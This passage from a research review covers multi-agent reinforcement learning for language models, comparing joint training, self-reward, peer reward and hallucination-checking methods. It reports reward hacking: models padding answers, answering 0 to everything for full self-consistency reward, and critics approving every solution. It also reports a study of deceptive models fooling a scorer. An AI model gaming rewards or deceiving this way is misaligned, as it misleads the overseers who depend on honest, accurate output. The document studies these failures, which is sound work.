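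Park and colleagues also tried to teach discussion by imitation. They generated 12,800 discussions with untrained models, kept the 1,280 that ended in a correct majority and had the highest scores, and trained the model to reproduce them. Accuracy fell to 57.8% in round two and 52.5% in round three, about 11 points below the untrained model in both rounds. One possible reason is that this selection favours easy questions that all the models answered correctly from the start, so the discussions contain few corrections to imitate. More or better-chosen examples might work.

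The coordination game implies that an agent would not learn to cooperate with a partner that never adapts. None of the MAPoRL experiments trained one agent with a fixed partner, so this prediction remains untested for language models.

### An individually trained model in every role

Zeng and colleagues ran the comparison that MAPoRL lacked. They trained three kinds of group with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and on programming:

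- **Generator and evaluator.** The generator writes a solution, and the evaluator accepts it or sends it back with criticism. In mathematics, the generator has up to three attempts.
- **Voting.** Three voters answer separately, and an aggregator selects or combines their answers.
- **Orchestrator and workers.** An orchestrator proposes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

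The researchers trained each group twice, once with shared weights and once with separate weights for each type of role, for a total of 36 training runs. They also trained a single model to answer alone, using the same algorithm and nominal number of training steps. As a control, they filled every role in each group with copies of this model, which had never trained with a partner. If the jointly trained group beats this control, its members probably learned something from one another.

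| Group (mathematics) | Model size | Untrained | Joint training, shared weights | Joint training, separate weights | Individually trained model in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 0.6B | 11.3% | 29.5% | 39.5% | 32.8% |
| | 1.7B | 28.7% | 50.5% | 57.6% | 48.4% |
| | 4B | 48.2% | 65.8% | 75.2% | 71.9% |
| Voting | 0.6B | 11.7% | 28.3% | 28.5% | 32.1% |
| | 1.7B | 31.2% | 46.5% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
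| | 4B | 53.0% | 59.4% | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| Orchestrator and workers | 0.6B | 13.0% | 31.6% | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| | 1.7B | 32.1% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 58.5% |
| | 4B | 54.8% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 76.1% |

Joint training improved every group, often doubling or tripling the accuracy of the smaller models. But the last column shows that individual training achieved as much or more for voting and for the orchestrator with workers, so comparing only the trained and untrained groups would overstate the benefit of learning to cooperate. Zeng and colleagues treat differences under about two points as ties. By that standard, only the generator and evaluator with separate weights beat the control at all three sizes.

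In programming, the same pair led the control by 4.0 points at the smallest size and 3.1 at the middle size, but trailed it by 9.0 points at the largest. Each group trained only once per setting, so nobody knows how much these figures would vary if training were repeated.

Voting and worker groups did not outperform the model that trained alone because their members had become weaker problem solvers. At 1.7 billion parameters, the voters' own answers in mathematics were right 43% of the time, compared with 45% for the individually trained model at a similar stage. For the workers, the figures were 37% and 50%. The groups had to make up this deficit by combining answers well, but they mostly learned simple ways to combine them. The trained aggregator scored about the same as choosing the most common answer, which requires no training. When two voters agreed against a third, the aggregator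 chose their answer in 89% of cases (177 of 199), up from 73% (304 of 414) before training.

### What the generator and evaluator learned

The evaluator in the successful pair did not learn to find mathematical mistakes. It learned to notice whether the generator had finished.

Each answer had a limit of 5,120 tokens, and many attempts reached it. The trained evaluator sent nearly all of these back, and the generator continued the work in its next turn. In the largest pair, 60% of first attempts hit the limit, compared with 23% for the individually trained model. Accuracy rose from 40% on first attempts to 75% on final answers.

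The evaluator accepted almost everything else. Before training, the largest evaluator rejected 464 of 692 finished but wrong first answers. After training, it rejected 1 of 11. There were only 11 because training had also changed the generator, which now finished a first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right. About 98% of its finished first attempts were correct, compared with 83% for the individually trained model. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the jointly trained generator finished far fewer attempts, probably on the easier problems. Its higher percentage therefore may not mean that it knows its own limits better.

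The pair had developed a division of labour in which the generator could leave work unfinished because the evaluator would return it. The evaluator's approval was informative only because of how this generator behaved. Paired with a different generator, the evaluator would probably approve most finished answers, right or wrong.

Zeng and colleagues then tested how much of this advantage they could reproduce without a trained evaluator or without joint training. The table gives accuracy in mathematics, with the average number of tokens written per problem in brackets.

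| System | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually trained model, one answer | 31.4% (3,500) | 49.9% (3,300) | 66.6% (2,900) |
| Same model, continuing whenever it hits the limit | 33.3% (4,000) | 55.9% (4,100) | 73.3% (3,400) |
| Same model, one answer with three times the limit | 34.6% (3,900) | 56.4% (4,100) | 76.3% (3,600) |
| Same model, majority vote over three answers | 36.9% (10,500) | 57.8% (10,000) | 74.0% (8,800) |
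| Jointly trained generator, continuing whenever it hits the limit | 34.3% (11,200) | 60.4% (6,700) | 74.9% (7,100) |
| Jointly trained generator and evaluator | 39.5% (14,100) | 57.6% (7,500) | 75.2% (7,600) |

At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that continues every unfinished attempt did as well as the trained evaluator. At the smallest size the evaluator was useful, but unexpectedly, it helped by solving problems itself. In 344 of the 408 cases where that pair turned a wrong first attempt into a right final answer, the evaluator stated the right answer before the generator did.

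Most of the pair's remaining advantage came from being allowed to write more. When the individually trained model could write up to three times as much, it nearly matched the pair at 1.7 billion parameters and slightly beat it at 4 billion, with about half the tokens. A vote over three of its answers also came close to the pair at both sizes. The best evidence that the jointly trained generator itself learned something extra is at 1.7 billion parameters, where it scored 4.5 points higher than the individually trained model under the same fixed rule, though it also wrote more. At the other two sizes, its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

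The pair learned a strategy that depends on having a partner, but the strategy mostly got around a limit the experimenters had set. It could still be useful in practice, since every model has a limit on how much it can write or keep in context at once.

### Giving each role the right credit

A shared reward teaches some of the wrong lessons. In the algorithm that Zeng and colleagues used, a group attempts each problem eight times, and every attempt earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for an attempt is

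(reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each successful attempt receives a signal of +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. Every role in an attempt receives the same signal, so when two voters are right and outvote a third, the third also gets +1.73 for its wrong answer.

In mathematics, about a quarter of the voters' rewarded answers were wrong, as were more than a third of the workers'. In one programming run, the workers stopped writing the marker that ends a block of code. The grader would have marked their programs wrong for this, but the synthesizer always added the marker to the final answer, so the omission did not reduce the workers' reward.

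Training that instead scored each voter on its own answer raised the best accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter voting group from 50.9% to 56.0%. This solution suits voting because every voter gives a complete answer. It would not suit a planner, which never answers the question, or an agent that offers a useful but incomplete idea.

In *Stronger-MAS*, when one agent writes a program and another writes tests for it, both earn a team reward based on how many reliable tests the program passes. The tester also earns a reward if a program known to be correct passes its tests, which discourages tests that demand the wrong behaviour. Some developers train only one role. According to Zeng and colleagues, the makers of the model Kimi K2.5 kept its sub-agents fixed because joint updates made it unclear which agent deserved credit and made training unstable.

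### Shared and separate weights

When the roles share weights, the training signal from one role can outweigh the signal from the others. The algorithm averages the signal over the tokens of each output, so a short output can have as much influence as a long one, or more. In the 1.7-billion-parameter voting group, the aggregator wrote about 160 tokens at a time and the voters about 2,200. The aggregator made one call in four but contributed 76% to 90% of the gradient, which determines how the weights change. The shared model was mostly learning to count votes, and its problem solving improved slowly.

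Zeng and colleagues corrected this by giving longer outputs more weight. The shared model then reached most of its improvement in 136 training steps instead of 281, nearly as fast as models with separate weights. So the slow learning came at least partly from how the outputs were weighted rather than from sharing itself.

Most groups peaked higher with separate weights, but several then got worse. The 1.7-billion-parameter voting group fell from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300, and the larger voting group fell from 68.1% to 54.9%. The voters' choice of words became more random, and more of their answers hit the length limit.

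The decline came from how the software divided up the updates. The three voters shared one set of weights, and each voter's answers triggered a separate adjustment, so those weights changed three times per training step while the aggregator's changed once. A single model trained alone with the same three adjustments per step also declined. When the researchers merged the three adjustments into one, the voting group kept improving and reached 60.9% at step 470.

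That last figure makes the verdict on voting less clear, because it is higher than any result for the individually trained model of the same size, including the 57.8% from its three-answer vote. But the comparison is uneven, because the merged group trained for longer than the model behind that vote and learned from three times as many attempts per problem. The figure also comes from a single run, but it suggests that some of the poor results for joint training came from poor settings, and that trained voting has not yet been tested fairly.

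Whether sharing weights helps also depends on how similar the agents' roles are. In *Stronger-MAS*, a small model writing programs and tests did better with separate weights (24.0% against 20.9% on one programming benchmark). On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, where both agents had to reason in similar ways, shared weights did better (39.6% against 35.2%).

### Tools, hints and equal budgets

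*Stronger-MAS* reports the largest improvement from joint training. Attempts at the same problem are hard to compare in a long conversation because their histories differ by the second round, so a better result may come from a better start. The paper's algorithm therefore has each agent write four candidate messages at every turn, all in reply to the same history. It compares the four and continues the conversation from the best.

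When finding a path through a ten-by-ten grid, a single trained agent succeeded 11% of the time with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 47% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Jointly trained pairs reached 97% and 96%. However, one member of each pair could write and run programs, and the pairs learned to solve the task with standard search algorithms. The single agent had no such partner. With the larger model, even an untrained pair reached 71%, which means that much of the gap between one agent and two did not come from learning to cooperate.

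A further test on the smaller model gives better evidence. When the researchers trained the two agents separately and then paired them, as Zeng and colleagues did with their control, the pair solved only 16% of the grids, compared with 96% for a jointly trained pair. The separately trained agents had barely learned the task, scoring 11.0% and 14.5% alone, so better individual training might have narrowed the gap. Still, an 80-point difference is hard to explain without some learned coordination.

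Gains over the untrained pair varied more elsewhere. With the 8-billion-parameter model and separate weights, joint training added 20 points on one year's problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only 0.1 on the olympiad problems and 0.5 on a set of programming contests. A tool can also help more than joint training. On school mathematics with Phi-3-mini, an untrained pair that could run programs scored 84.4%, while agents trained with MAPoRL that could not run programs scored 81.0%.

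*CORE* (Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which models help one another during training but never exchange messages afterwards. Each model first tries a problem alone. If any attempt succeeds, its reasoning, without the final answer, becomes a hint for a second attempt. A model that fails at first but succeeds with the hint earns a bonus. Further rewards encourage the models to solve problems in different ways, so that they make fewer of the same mistakes.

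The main result is a score of 99.54% on school mathematics for two jointly trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. A problem counts as solved if either model gets it right in either of two tries, so a user would have to know which of the four answers to pick. Two models trained separately with another method scored 87.20% under the same rule. That is a fairer baseline than the single-model score of 82.50% in the paper's abstract, but the training methods still differ.

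The effect of the hints alone is smaller. When Mishra and colleagues removed the second attempt, a different pair's score on harder mathematics fell from 92.08% to 88.90%. They also tested a vote that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Three models voting together scored 81.20% on AIME problems, while the best of them alone scored 78.45%. This lead is about five of the 193 problems and could be due to chance. The individual models benefited more clearly. On school mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 92.49% of problems in one try, compared with 82.50% with the other method, despite training on far fewer examples.

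Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI*, came closest to giving the group and the single model the same budget. MARTI is open-source software that runs several kinds of group and trains each agent on rewards from a central scoring system. Both before and after training, they compared a two-round debate between two agents to a vote over four answers, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The scores are averages over three sets of mathematics problems.

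| | Debate between two agents | Vote over four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.5% | 20.4% |
| Trained | 32.1% | 30.0% |

Debate scored slightly below the vote before joint training and slightly above it afterward, as one would expect if the agents had learned to use each other's answers. Both systems write four answers, but the debaters also read each other's. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, with the written share of a call at 0.8, the debate uses the same budget as 5.6 answers, so the vote should have had one or two more. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the individually trained model performs in the debate. They also report higher scores for a reasoning model, but that model was trained on the same AIME problems used to test it.

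### Reliability beyond the final answer

In these experiments, learned cooperation helped most when partners could do something for each other, such as running a program or finishing an incomplete solution. Agents that did the same job gained less over individually trained models, and some of that gain disappeared once the single model could write more or take a vote among several of its own answers. All the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may need less help from a partner or be better at giving it.

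Both the rewards and the measures of success depended on correct answers, so false claims, calibration and consistency were not measured. Mishra and colleagues suggest that training models to make different mistakes also makes their agreement a better sign of confidence. Testing this would require measuring how often unanimous answers were wrong before and after training.

The scores overstate the reliability of some behaviour during training. Park and colleagues found that their models learned to satisfy the verifier with very short answers containing little reasoning. After the researchers penalized short answers, models working on ANLI padded theirs with meaningless text. Others repeated words or added stray symbols after the final answer. Further penalties and a check for proper reasoning greatly reduced these behaviours, but each fix came after someone had noticed the problem.

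Trained partners can also become dependent on each other. *Stronger-MAS* reports that when the two agents in the grid task swapped roles, success fell from 96% to 6%. The drop shows how far the agents had specialised, and it suggests that replacing one member of a trained group could harm performance. A milder test would keep the roles the same and pair each agent with an unfamiliar partner.

Hostile partners pose a related risk. In MAPoRL, agents receive the verifier's scores as ordinary text, and training rewards them for making good use of those scores. A participant that could forge a high score might therefore persuade a trained agent more easily than an untrained one. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead agents to collaborate with malicious ones, but they tested only agents that shared a goal.

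## Joint training in which models reward one another

Many questions have no answer key or dependable verifier, so some researchers train models with a peer reward, which they compute from other models' answers. This makes far more questions usable for training, but it does not penalize mistakes that all the models share.

### How a model trained on its own votes goes wrong

The simplest way to train without an answer key uses a single model. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers a question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. Training on these rewards makes the majority answer more likely, so the next majority is usually larger. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not it is right.

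A model rewarded when its own attempts agree can also learn to give matching answers that don't address the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained this way on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts at each question agreed, so it earned the full reward both times. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same pattern over a training run, in which the reward jumped while accuracy on other questions collapsed.

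Yet self-reward often works well at first, even though many of its targets are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) attribute this to the way each update combines the training signals from many questions. At practical batch sizes, a question's own signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, so wrong targets do little harm if their effects cancel out.

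Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards of a small model. When they reversed about 20% of the rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction. They then reversed the same share by a fixed rule, which penalized the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. The cosine between the corrupted and correct updates fell to 0.29, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. When the rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the cosine was negative.

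In short training runs, rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 74.7% to 77.2%. Rewarding it for matching the true answer raised vote accuracy to 84.5%. Self-reward raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 points, far more than it raised the accuracy of the vote, so it had mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more often.

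Answering 0 to everything is the same error on every question, which may be why it can take over once it appears. A better training target would come from a source that tends to make different errors. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took targets from the same model's answers to a reworded question, or from a copy of the model that changed more slowly. With rewording, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 93.7% on school mathematics, compared with 89.8% for ordinary majority-vote targets. Both sources still derive from one model, so they probably share many of its mistakes.

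### Co-RL step by step

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, take the target from a different model. With two language models, each training step works as follows:

1. Each model answers the same question 12 times without seeing the other's answers.
2. Each model's most common answer becomes the other model's target.
3. An answer earns 1 if it matches the target and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for that model's 12 answers, then updates the two models separately.

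The models share no weights and exchange no messages, and each can work alone after training. Suppose model A mostly answers 17 and model B mostly answers 19.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Its 12 answers | 17 eight times, 19 four times | 19 ten times, 17 twice |
| Its target | 19 | 17 |
| Training signal for answers that match | +1.41 | +2.24 |
| Training signal for the others | −0.71 | −0.45 |

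If B's answer of 19 is right, A moves towards it, but B earns its reward for the two wrong answers and moves away from it. If A's answer of 17 is right, B moves towards it and A moves away. If the right answer is 21, both models earn rewards only for wrong answers. The rewards are the same in all three cases because the procedure never uses the right answer. Under self-reward, A would have become more confident in 17 and B more confident in 19.

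### Why the more confident model prevails

It may seem that A and B would simply swap answers. Yang and colleagues analyse what happens over many updates. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that A and B give the right answer. The rate at which p_A changes is

q(p_A) × φ(p_B)

φ(p_B) runs from −1, when B's majority is always wrong, to +1, when it is always right. The factor q(p_A) is always positive and is largest when A is undecided. The same formula, with A and B exchanged, applies to B. Both models end up always right if p_A + p_B starts above 1, and always wrong if it starts below 1.

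Suppose the answers in the table reflect the models' true probabilities. If 19 is right, the two models' probabilities of giving the right answer sum to 1/3 + 5/6, or about 1.17, and both learn it. If 17 is right, they sum to 2/3 + 1/6, or about 0.83, and both learn the wrong answer. Both models settle on B's answer in either case because B is more confident. B's majority answer is almost always 19, whereas A's is 17 only about 88% of the time, and A's answers are also more evenly split. A therefore initially moves towards 19 nearly three times as fast as B moves towards 17. Once A also favours 19, each model reinforces the other's preference for it.

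Yang and colleagues emphasise that the exchange makes it easier for both models to end up right. Under self-reward, each model must start with a better than 50% chance of answering a question correctly, whereas in the exchange a strong model can make up for a weak one. In their example, one model is right with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.2 on the rest, and the other model's probabilities are reversed. Self-reward would leave each with 50% accuracy, while the exchange would bring both to 100%.

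But the exchange also makes it easier for both models to end up wrong. If their probabilities of giving the right answer start at 0.6 and 0.3, self-reward leaves one model correct, while the exchange leaves both wrong. If every pair of starting probabilities were equally common, the exchange would double both the share of questions that both models get right and the share that both get wrong, from a quarter to a half each. Average accuracy would stay the same. The exchange raises accuracy only if, when the models disagree, the one that is right tends to be more confident. When both end up wrong, the exchange also removes the disagreement that might have alerted a user to the error.

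The analysis assumes that the models learn at the same rate in very small steps, and it treats all wrong answers as a single answer. It also treats each question separately, although Wilson and colleagues found that a model's answer to a question changes mostly because of training on other questions. The theory shows how a confident partner can prevail, but because of these simplifications it can't predict the outcome of a real training run.

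### Accuracy and stability under Co-RL

Yang and colleagues trained pairs of models on competition mathematics and tested them on seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. In one version, Co-RL+, the two models came from different families, and one trained on reworded questions. The table gives each model's average accuracy.

| Model | Before training | Own majority (TTRL) | Best method using one model and no answer key | Co-RL+ | True answers |
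|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Co-RL+ improved every model by 3.0 to 7.9 points and beat the best single-model method by 0.8 to 2.0 points. It also slightly beat training on true answers, but this doesn't show that a partner's guesses are better to train on than true answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on true answers gave higher scores on all three mathematics tests and two of the three programming tests. Co-RL+ led overall mainly because it scored 31.3% against 24.2% on the science test, although the training did not cover science.

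The two methods differed more in stability. By the end of training, the two larger models scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 with Co-RL than with TTRL. In the benchmark results, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 2 points higher with Co-RL on the same test, so the TTRL results there probably come from a checkpoint saved before accuracy collapsed. A developer who could tell when to stop training might therefore get most of the benefit from self-reward alone. But without an answer key, it is hard to tell when accuracy starts to fall, because the reward keeps rising.

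Self-reward can make a model worse. On one set of problems with images, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 51.9% to 48.0% under TTRL but rose to 54.4% under Co-RL. Co-RL beat TTRL in six of the eight combinations of image model and training set.

Co-RL trains two models, so it uses about twice the computation of TTRL on one model. For a fairer comparison, Yang and colleagues trained both members of each pair separately with TTRL and allowed every system eight answers per question. On three mathematics tests, a vote across the smaller pair averaged 66.9% after Co-RL and 64.9% after separate training. For the larger pair, the figures were 72.3% and 69.7%. With eight answers from the jointly trained Qwen2.5-7B alone, accuracy was 73.0%, so the gain from joint training didn't depend on using both models afterwards.

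Another test compares mutual teaching with one-way teaching. Qwen2.5-7B reached 55.8% on the seven benchmarks when Qwen2.5-3B only supplied targets for it, and 57.4% when the two models taught each other. Qwen2.5-3B improved too, from 42.1% to 47.8%. This is some of the best evidence that having both models learn matters, although the 1.6-point lead might change if the training were repeated.

### Partners from different families

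A partner can correct a model only on questions where their errors differ. Before training, Yang and colleagues measured how much the errors differed within each of twelve pairs of models on 500 competition problems.

| Pair | Exactly one model is right | Both give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different families | 29–33% of problems | 1.8–4.4% |
| Same family, different size or generation | 24% | 3.8–4.2% |
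| The same model, sampled twice | 19–25% | 3.0–5.2% |

Pairs of Qwen models of different sizes or generations were hardly more complementary than two samples from one model. Pairs from different model families had more chances to correct each other, though their rates of identical wrong answers overlapped with those of the other pairs.

The difference persisted during training. At the end, the majority answers of two models that had started as identical copies agreed on 79.8% of questions, on average. Agreement was 68.4% for models from different families and fell to 60.4% with reworded questions. Across twelve runs, lower agreement correlated with a larger gain over TTRL (0.88). However, the researchers added the sources of diversity in a fixed order, and rewording also gives a model more varied practice, so the lower agreement may not have caused the gains.

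These figures also show that the models had converged less completely than the theory predicts. They still disagreed on some answers, and that disagreement could be used to flag doubtful ones, but nobody tested how well this works.

### A shared vote

In Co-RL, a model's own answers don't contribute to its target. In *Wisdom of the Crowd*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead give all the models one shared target, to which every model contributes. Their method, RLCCF, weights each model's votes by its self-consistency, the share of its answers that match its most common answer.

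In the earlier example, A's votes would have a weight of 8/12 and B's a weight of 10/12. The answer 17 would score 8 × 0.67 + 2 × 0.83 = 7, and 19 would score 4 × 0.67 + 10 × 0.83 = 11. Both models would then earn rewards for answering 19, so the more confident model's answer would win immediately and B would never be pushed towards 17. If B is wrong, neither model gets any signal in favour of the right answer.

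Yuan and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on 700 mathematics problems. Each model supplied 16 answers per problem. In the comparison with TTRL, a single model supplied all 64 answers.

| Average over four mathematics tests | Before training | TTRL | RLCCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 40.3% | 40.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.0% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
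| InternLM3-8B | 34.5% | 39.7% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 24.0% | 25.5% |
| Vote among all four | 48.7% | 48.1% | 50.9% |

The shared target was right more often than TTRL's throughout training, but the final benefit was tiny for two of the models. Individual models improved by up to 8.7 points, while the vote among them improved by only 2.2. The models probably learned mostly to give answers that the group could already find by voting. This is still useful to someone who wants to run one model instead of four.

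The argument for RLCCF depends on each model's bias being independent of the others' and on the biases averaging out to zero. Yuan and colleagues consider this reasonable because the models have different developers, architectures and training data. However, the studies of correlated errors found such correlations even between models from different companies.

The weighting also depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy. On MATH-500, self-consistency and accuracy were closely related for all four models. Weighting the votes during training raised the final group vote's average accuracy on the four mathematics tests from 49.6% to 50.9%. On harder science questions, Ding found that a model's answers were often wrong even when they strongly agreed with one another. In such a field, the weights could give a confident mistake more influence.

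### A judge inside the discussion

Majority targets don't suit answers that come in many equally good forms, such as essays. CoMAS, the method of Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, takes its rewards from a discussion instead. One agent proposes a solution, another looks for mistakes, and a third reads both and gives the solution a score from 1 to 3. The solver earns

(score − 1) / 2

and the critic earns 1 minus that amount. A score of 3 gives the solver everything, and a score of 1 gives everything to the critic. The scorer earns nothing for its verdict and loses a point only if it uses the wrong format. Solver and critic therefore compete within each exchange, so CoMAS is cooperative only in the looser sense that agents take turns in every role and learn from the same discussions.

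With four copies of Qwen2.5-3B, training raised the accuracy of a single answer by 0.7 to 2.2 points on each of seven benchmarks. The largest gains came in a conversational set-up called AutoGen, where accuracy on school mathematics rose from 52.6% to 72.4%. But the untrained model scored 84.0% on the same test when it answered alone, so training seems mainly to have recovered some of the accuracy the model lost in AutoGen.

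Another experiment removed the scorer. Critics judged solutions directly and earned rewards for agreeing with one another, while solvers earned rewards when critics approved their solutions. The average reward climbed towards its maximum because the agents learned to approve every solution, whether or not it was correct. Average accuracy ended below that of the untrained model.

The rewards were noisy even with the scorer. Xue and colleagues checked them against known answers and found that the share of rewarded solutions that were correct rose from 39.5% to 50.1% during training, while accuracy on validation questions rose from 38.4% to 45.8%. If the two measures cover similar tasks, approving solutions at random would have lowered the share of correct ones by only one to four points. Such a weak reward might still help if its errors are random enough to cancel out.

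A reasonable score can also rest on false reasons. In one published exchange, a solver calculating the length of a copper wire used a radius ten times too large. The critic spotted this but also objected to correct steps, and the scorer blamed the solver's value of π, which was correct. CoMAS rewards the critic if the score is low, even if half its criticisms are made up.

Pairing different models helped here too. A pair of Qwen and Llama improved single answers by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 0.3 for two copies of Qwen. But in the AutoGen set-up, the two copies of Qwen gained more.

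### Rewarding answers that are informative

Economists have long studied how to get honest reports from people when nobody can check them. One of their methods, peer prediction, pays people for reports that help predict what others will report, rather than for matching them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely a peer's answer is before and after reading the answer under evaluation. The score is

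log P(peer's answer | this answer) − log P(peer's answer)

If the expert gives the peer's answer a probability of 10% beforehand and 40% afterwards, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability was already 90% and stays there, the score is zero. Matching a peer on something obvious therefore scores nothing, while a full solution can score highly even if the peer got the question wrong, because someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong. Answering 0 to every question would also score nothing, provided the expert already knew that all the models did so.

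Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is a stable outcome, and the one with the highest reward, if all the models and the expert start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. If their beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately when the group is large and varied. The result covers one model starting to deceive while the others stay honest, but not several models deceiving together.

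They tested the method as a training signal on an 8-billion-parameter model that they had first trained on 50,000 deceptive answers. The expert, with only 135 million parameters, scored the answers of four copies of Llama, one of which had instructions to deceive. They then trained the model to favour high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. This restored most of the accuracy that the deceptive training had removed, and worked better than using ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge, but it had little effect on an ordinary model. The researchers collected the scores in advance and updated only one model, so this was not joint training.

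When at least two of the four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive answers higher than the honest ones. A much smaller expert was less susceptible to deception, though its results were mixed with three deceivers. The correlation between scores and accuracy across subject areas was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge, where false claims are a common problem, it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy.

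### Shared and confident errors

The rising accuracy of the targets in Co-RL and RLCCF is evidence against a general slide into shared mistakes, at least in mathematics and over training runs of this length. The remaining mistakes could still become harder to notice. Suppose two models give the same answer on 50 of 100 questions before training, and 46 of those answers are right. After training they agree on 80 questions, and 68 of those answers are right. The models now agree on more correct answers, but the share of agreed answers that are wrong has risen from 8% to 15%.

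None of the three joint-training studies reports how often models give identical wrong answers after training, and none measures calibration or hallucination. Yang and colleagues counted identical wrong answers only in the original models. It would be useful to repeat the count after joint training and compare it with the count for models trained separately to similar accuracy.

The closest available measurement comes from self-reward. Wilson and colleagues compared how often a model's answers matched its own majority answer with how often they were correct. Before training, this self-agreement overstated accuracy by 9 points. The gap grew to 15 points when the model trained on its own majority answers, but stayed at 9 to 10 points when it trained on true answers. Training with a partner that makes different errors might limit this overconfidence, or might spread it to both models.

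## Joint training to reduce false claims and express doubt

A reward for the right final answer doesn't penalize false statements along the way, and it is the same whether the model sounds certain or doubtful. Some researchers have therefore designed training that penalizes the group for false claims or misplaced confidence. Their experiments differ in how much the models learn together and in whether a single model was trained on the same signal for comparison.

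### A checker that cannot see the answer

A model that reviews a text often repeats the text's mistakes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, try to prevent this by hiding the text from the reviewer. One model, with one set of weights, plays three roles in answering a question from a set of documents:

1. The solver reads the question and the documents and writes an answer.
2. The proposer reads the solver's answer and turns each important number in it into a question.
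3. The checker answers those questions from the documents, without seeing the solver's text or figures.

Suppose the documents report that a trial enrolled 240 patients and that 31 of them left early, mostly because they moved away. The solver writes, "Of the 420 patients in the trial, 31 left early because of side effects."

| Proposer's question | Solver's figure | Checker's figure | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
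| How many patients did the trial enrol? | 420 | 240 | No |
| How many patients left the trial early? | 31 | 31 | Yes |

The reward is 0 if every figure matches and −1 otherwise, so the misquoted 420 penalizes the whole answer, including the correct 31. The invented side effects go undetected because that claim contains no number.

Training updates the model on both the solver's answer and the checker's replies, using the same reward for each. In the example, the checker loses a point even though it read the documents correctly. Over many questions, the reward still favors accuracy in both roles. Because the checker can't copy the solver's figure, its best chance of matching that figure is to read the documents carefully.

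The reward never uses a known correct answer, so it is a peer reward within a single model. If both roles misread a table in the same way, they earn the full reward. The checker takes a majority vote over several of its own answers to each question, but voting can't correct a mistake that the checker makes every time.

### Results on hallucination tests

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 4,721 biomedical questions and, in a separate run, on 9,000 general ones. A much larger model then judged whether answers on several benchmarks agreed with their sources.

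| Share of answers judged faithful | Before training | Biomedical training | General training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | 71.3% | 86.7% | 92.7% |
| RAGTruth, text written from data | 48.7% | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| RAGTruth, questions | 63.3% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| FaithBench | 37.5% | 56.9% | 52.8% |
| FACTS Grounding | 57.1% | 85.2% | 80.1% |

These gains are large, but the scoring method may exaggerate them. The model answered each item eight times, and the majority of the judge's eight verdicts decided the result. If the chance that a single answer is faithful rises from 40% to 60%, the chance that at least five out of eight are faithful rises from 17% to 59%. Li and colleagues also reported the saved version of the model with the highest average score on the test benchmarks, which favours the trained model. The paper gives the original model's score for writing text from data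 as 48.7% in one place and 28.7% in another, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

The method also worked on a second model, Qwen3-8B, whose average over the three RAGTruth tasks and FACTS Grounding rose from 49.0% to 65.0% with general training.

The most useful comparison for judging whether cooperation produced these gains is with a version that learned only from the solver's answers. In that version, the checker still supplied the reward, but its replies did not contribute to the updates. The table averages results on the same four hallucination tests and on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

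| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination tests | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 19.3% |
| General questions, solver only | 79.5% | 31.6% |
| General questions, solver and checker | 78.8% | 37.8% |
| Biomedical questions, solver only | 72.4% | 29.2% |
| Biomedical questions, solver and checker | 76.6% | 35.7% |

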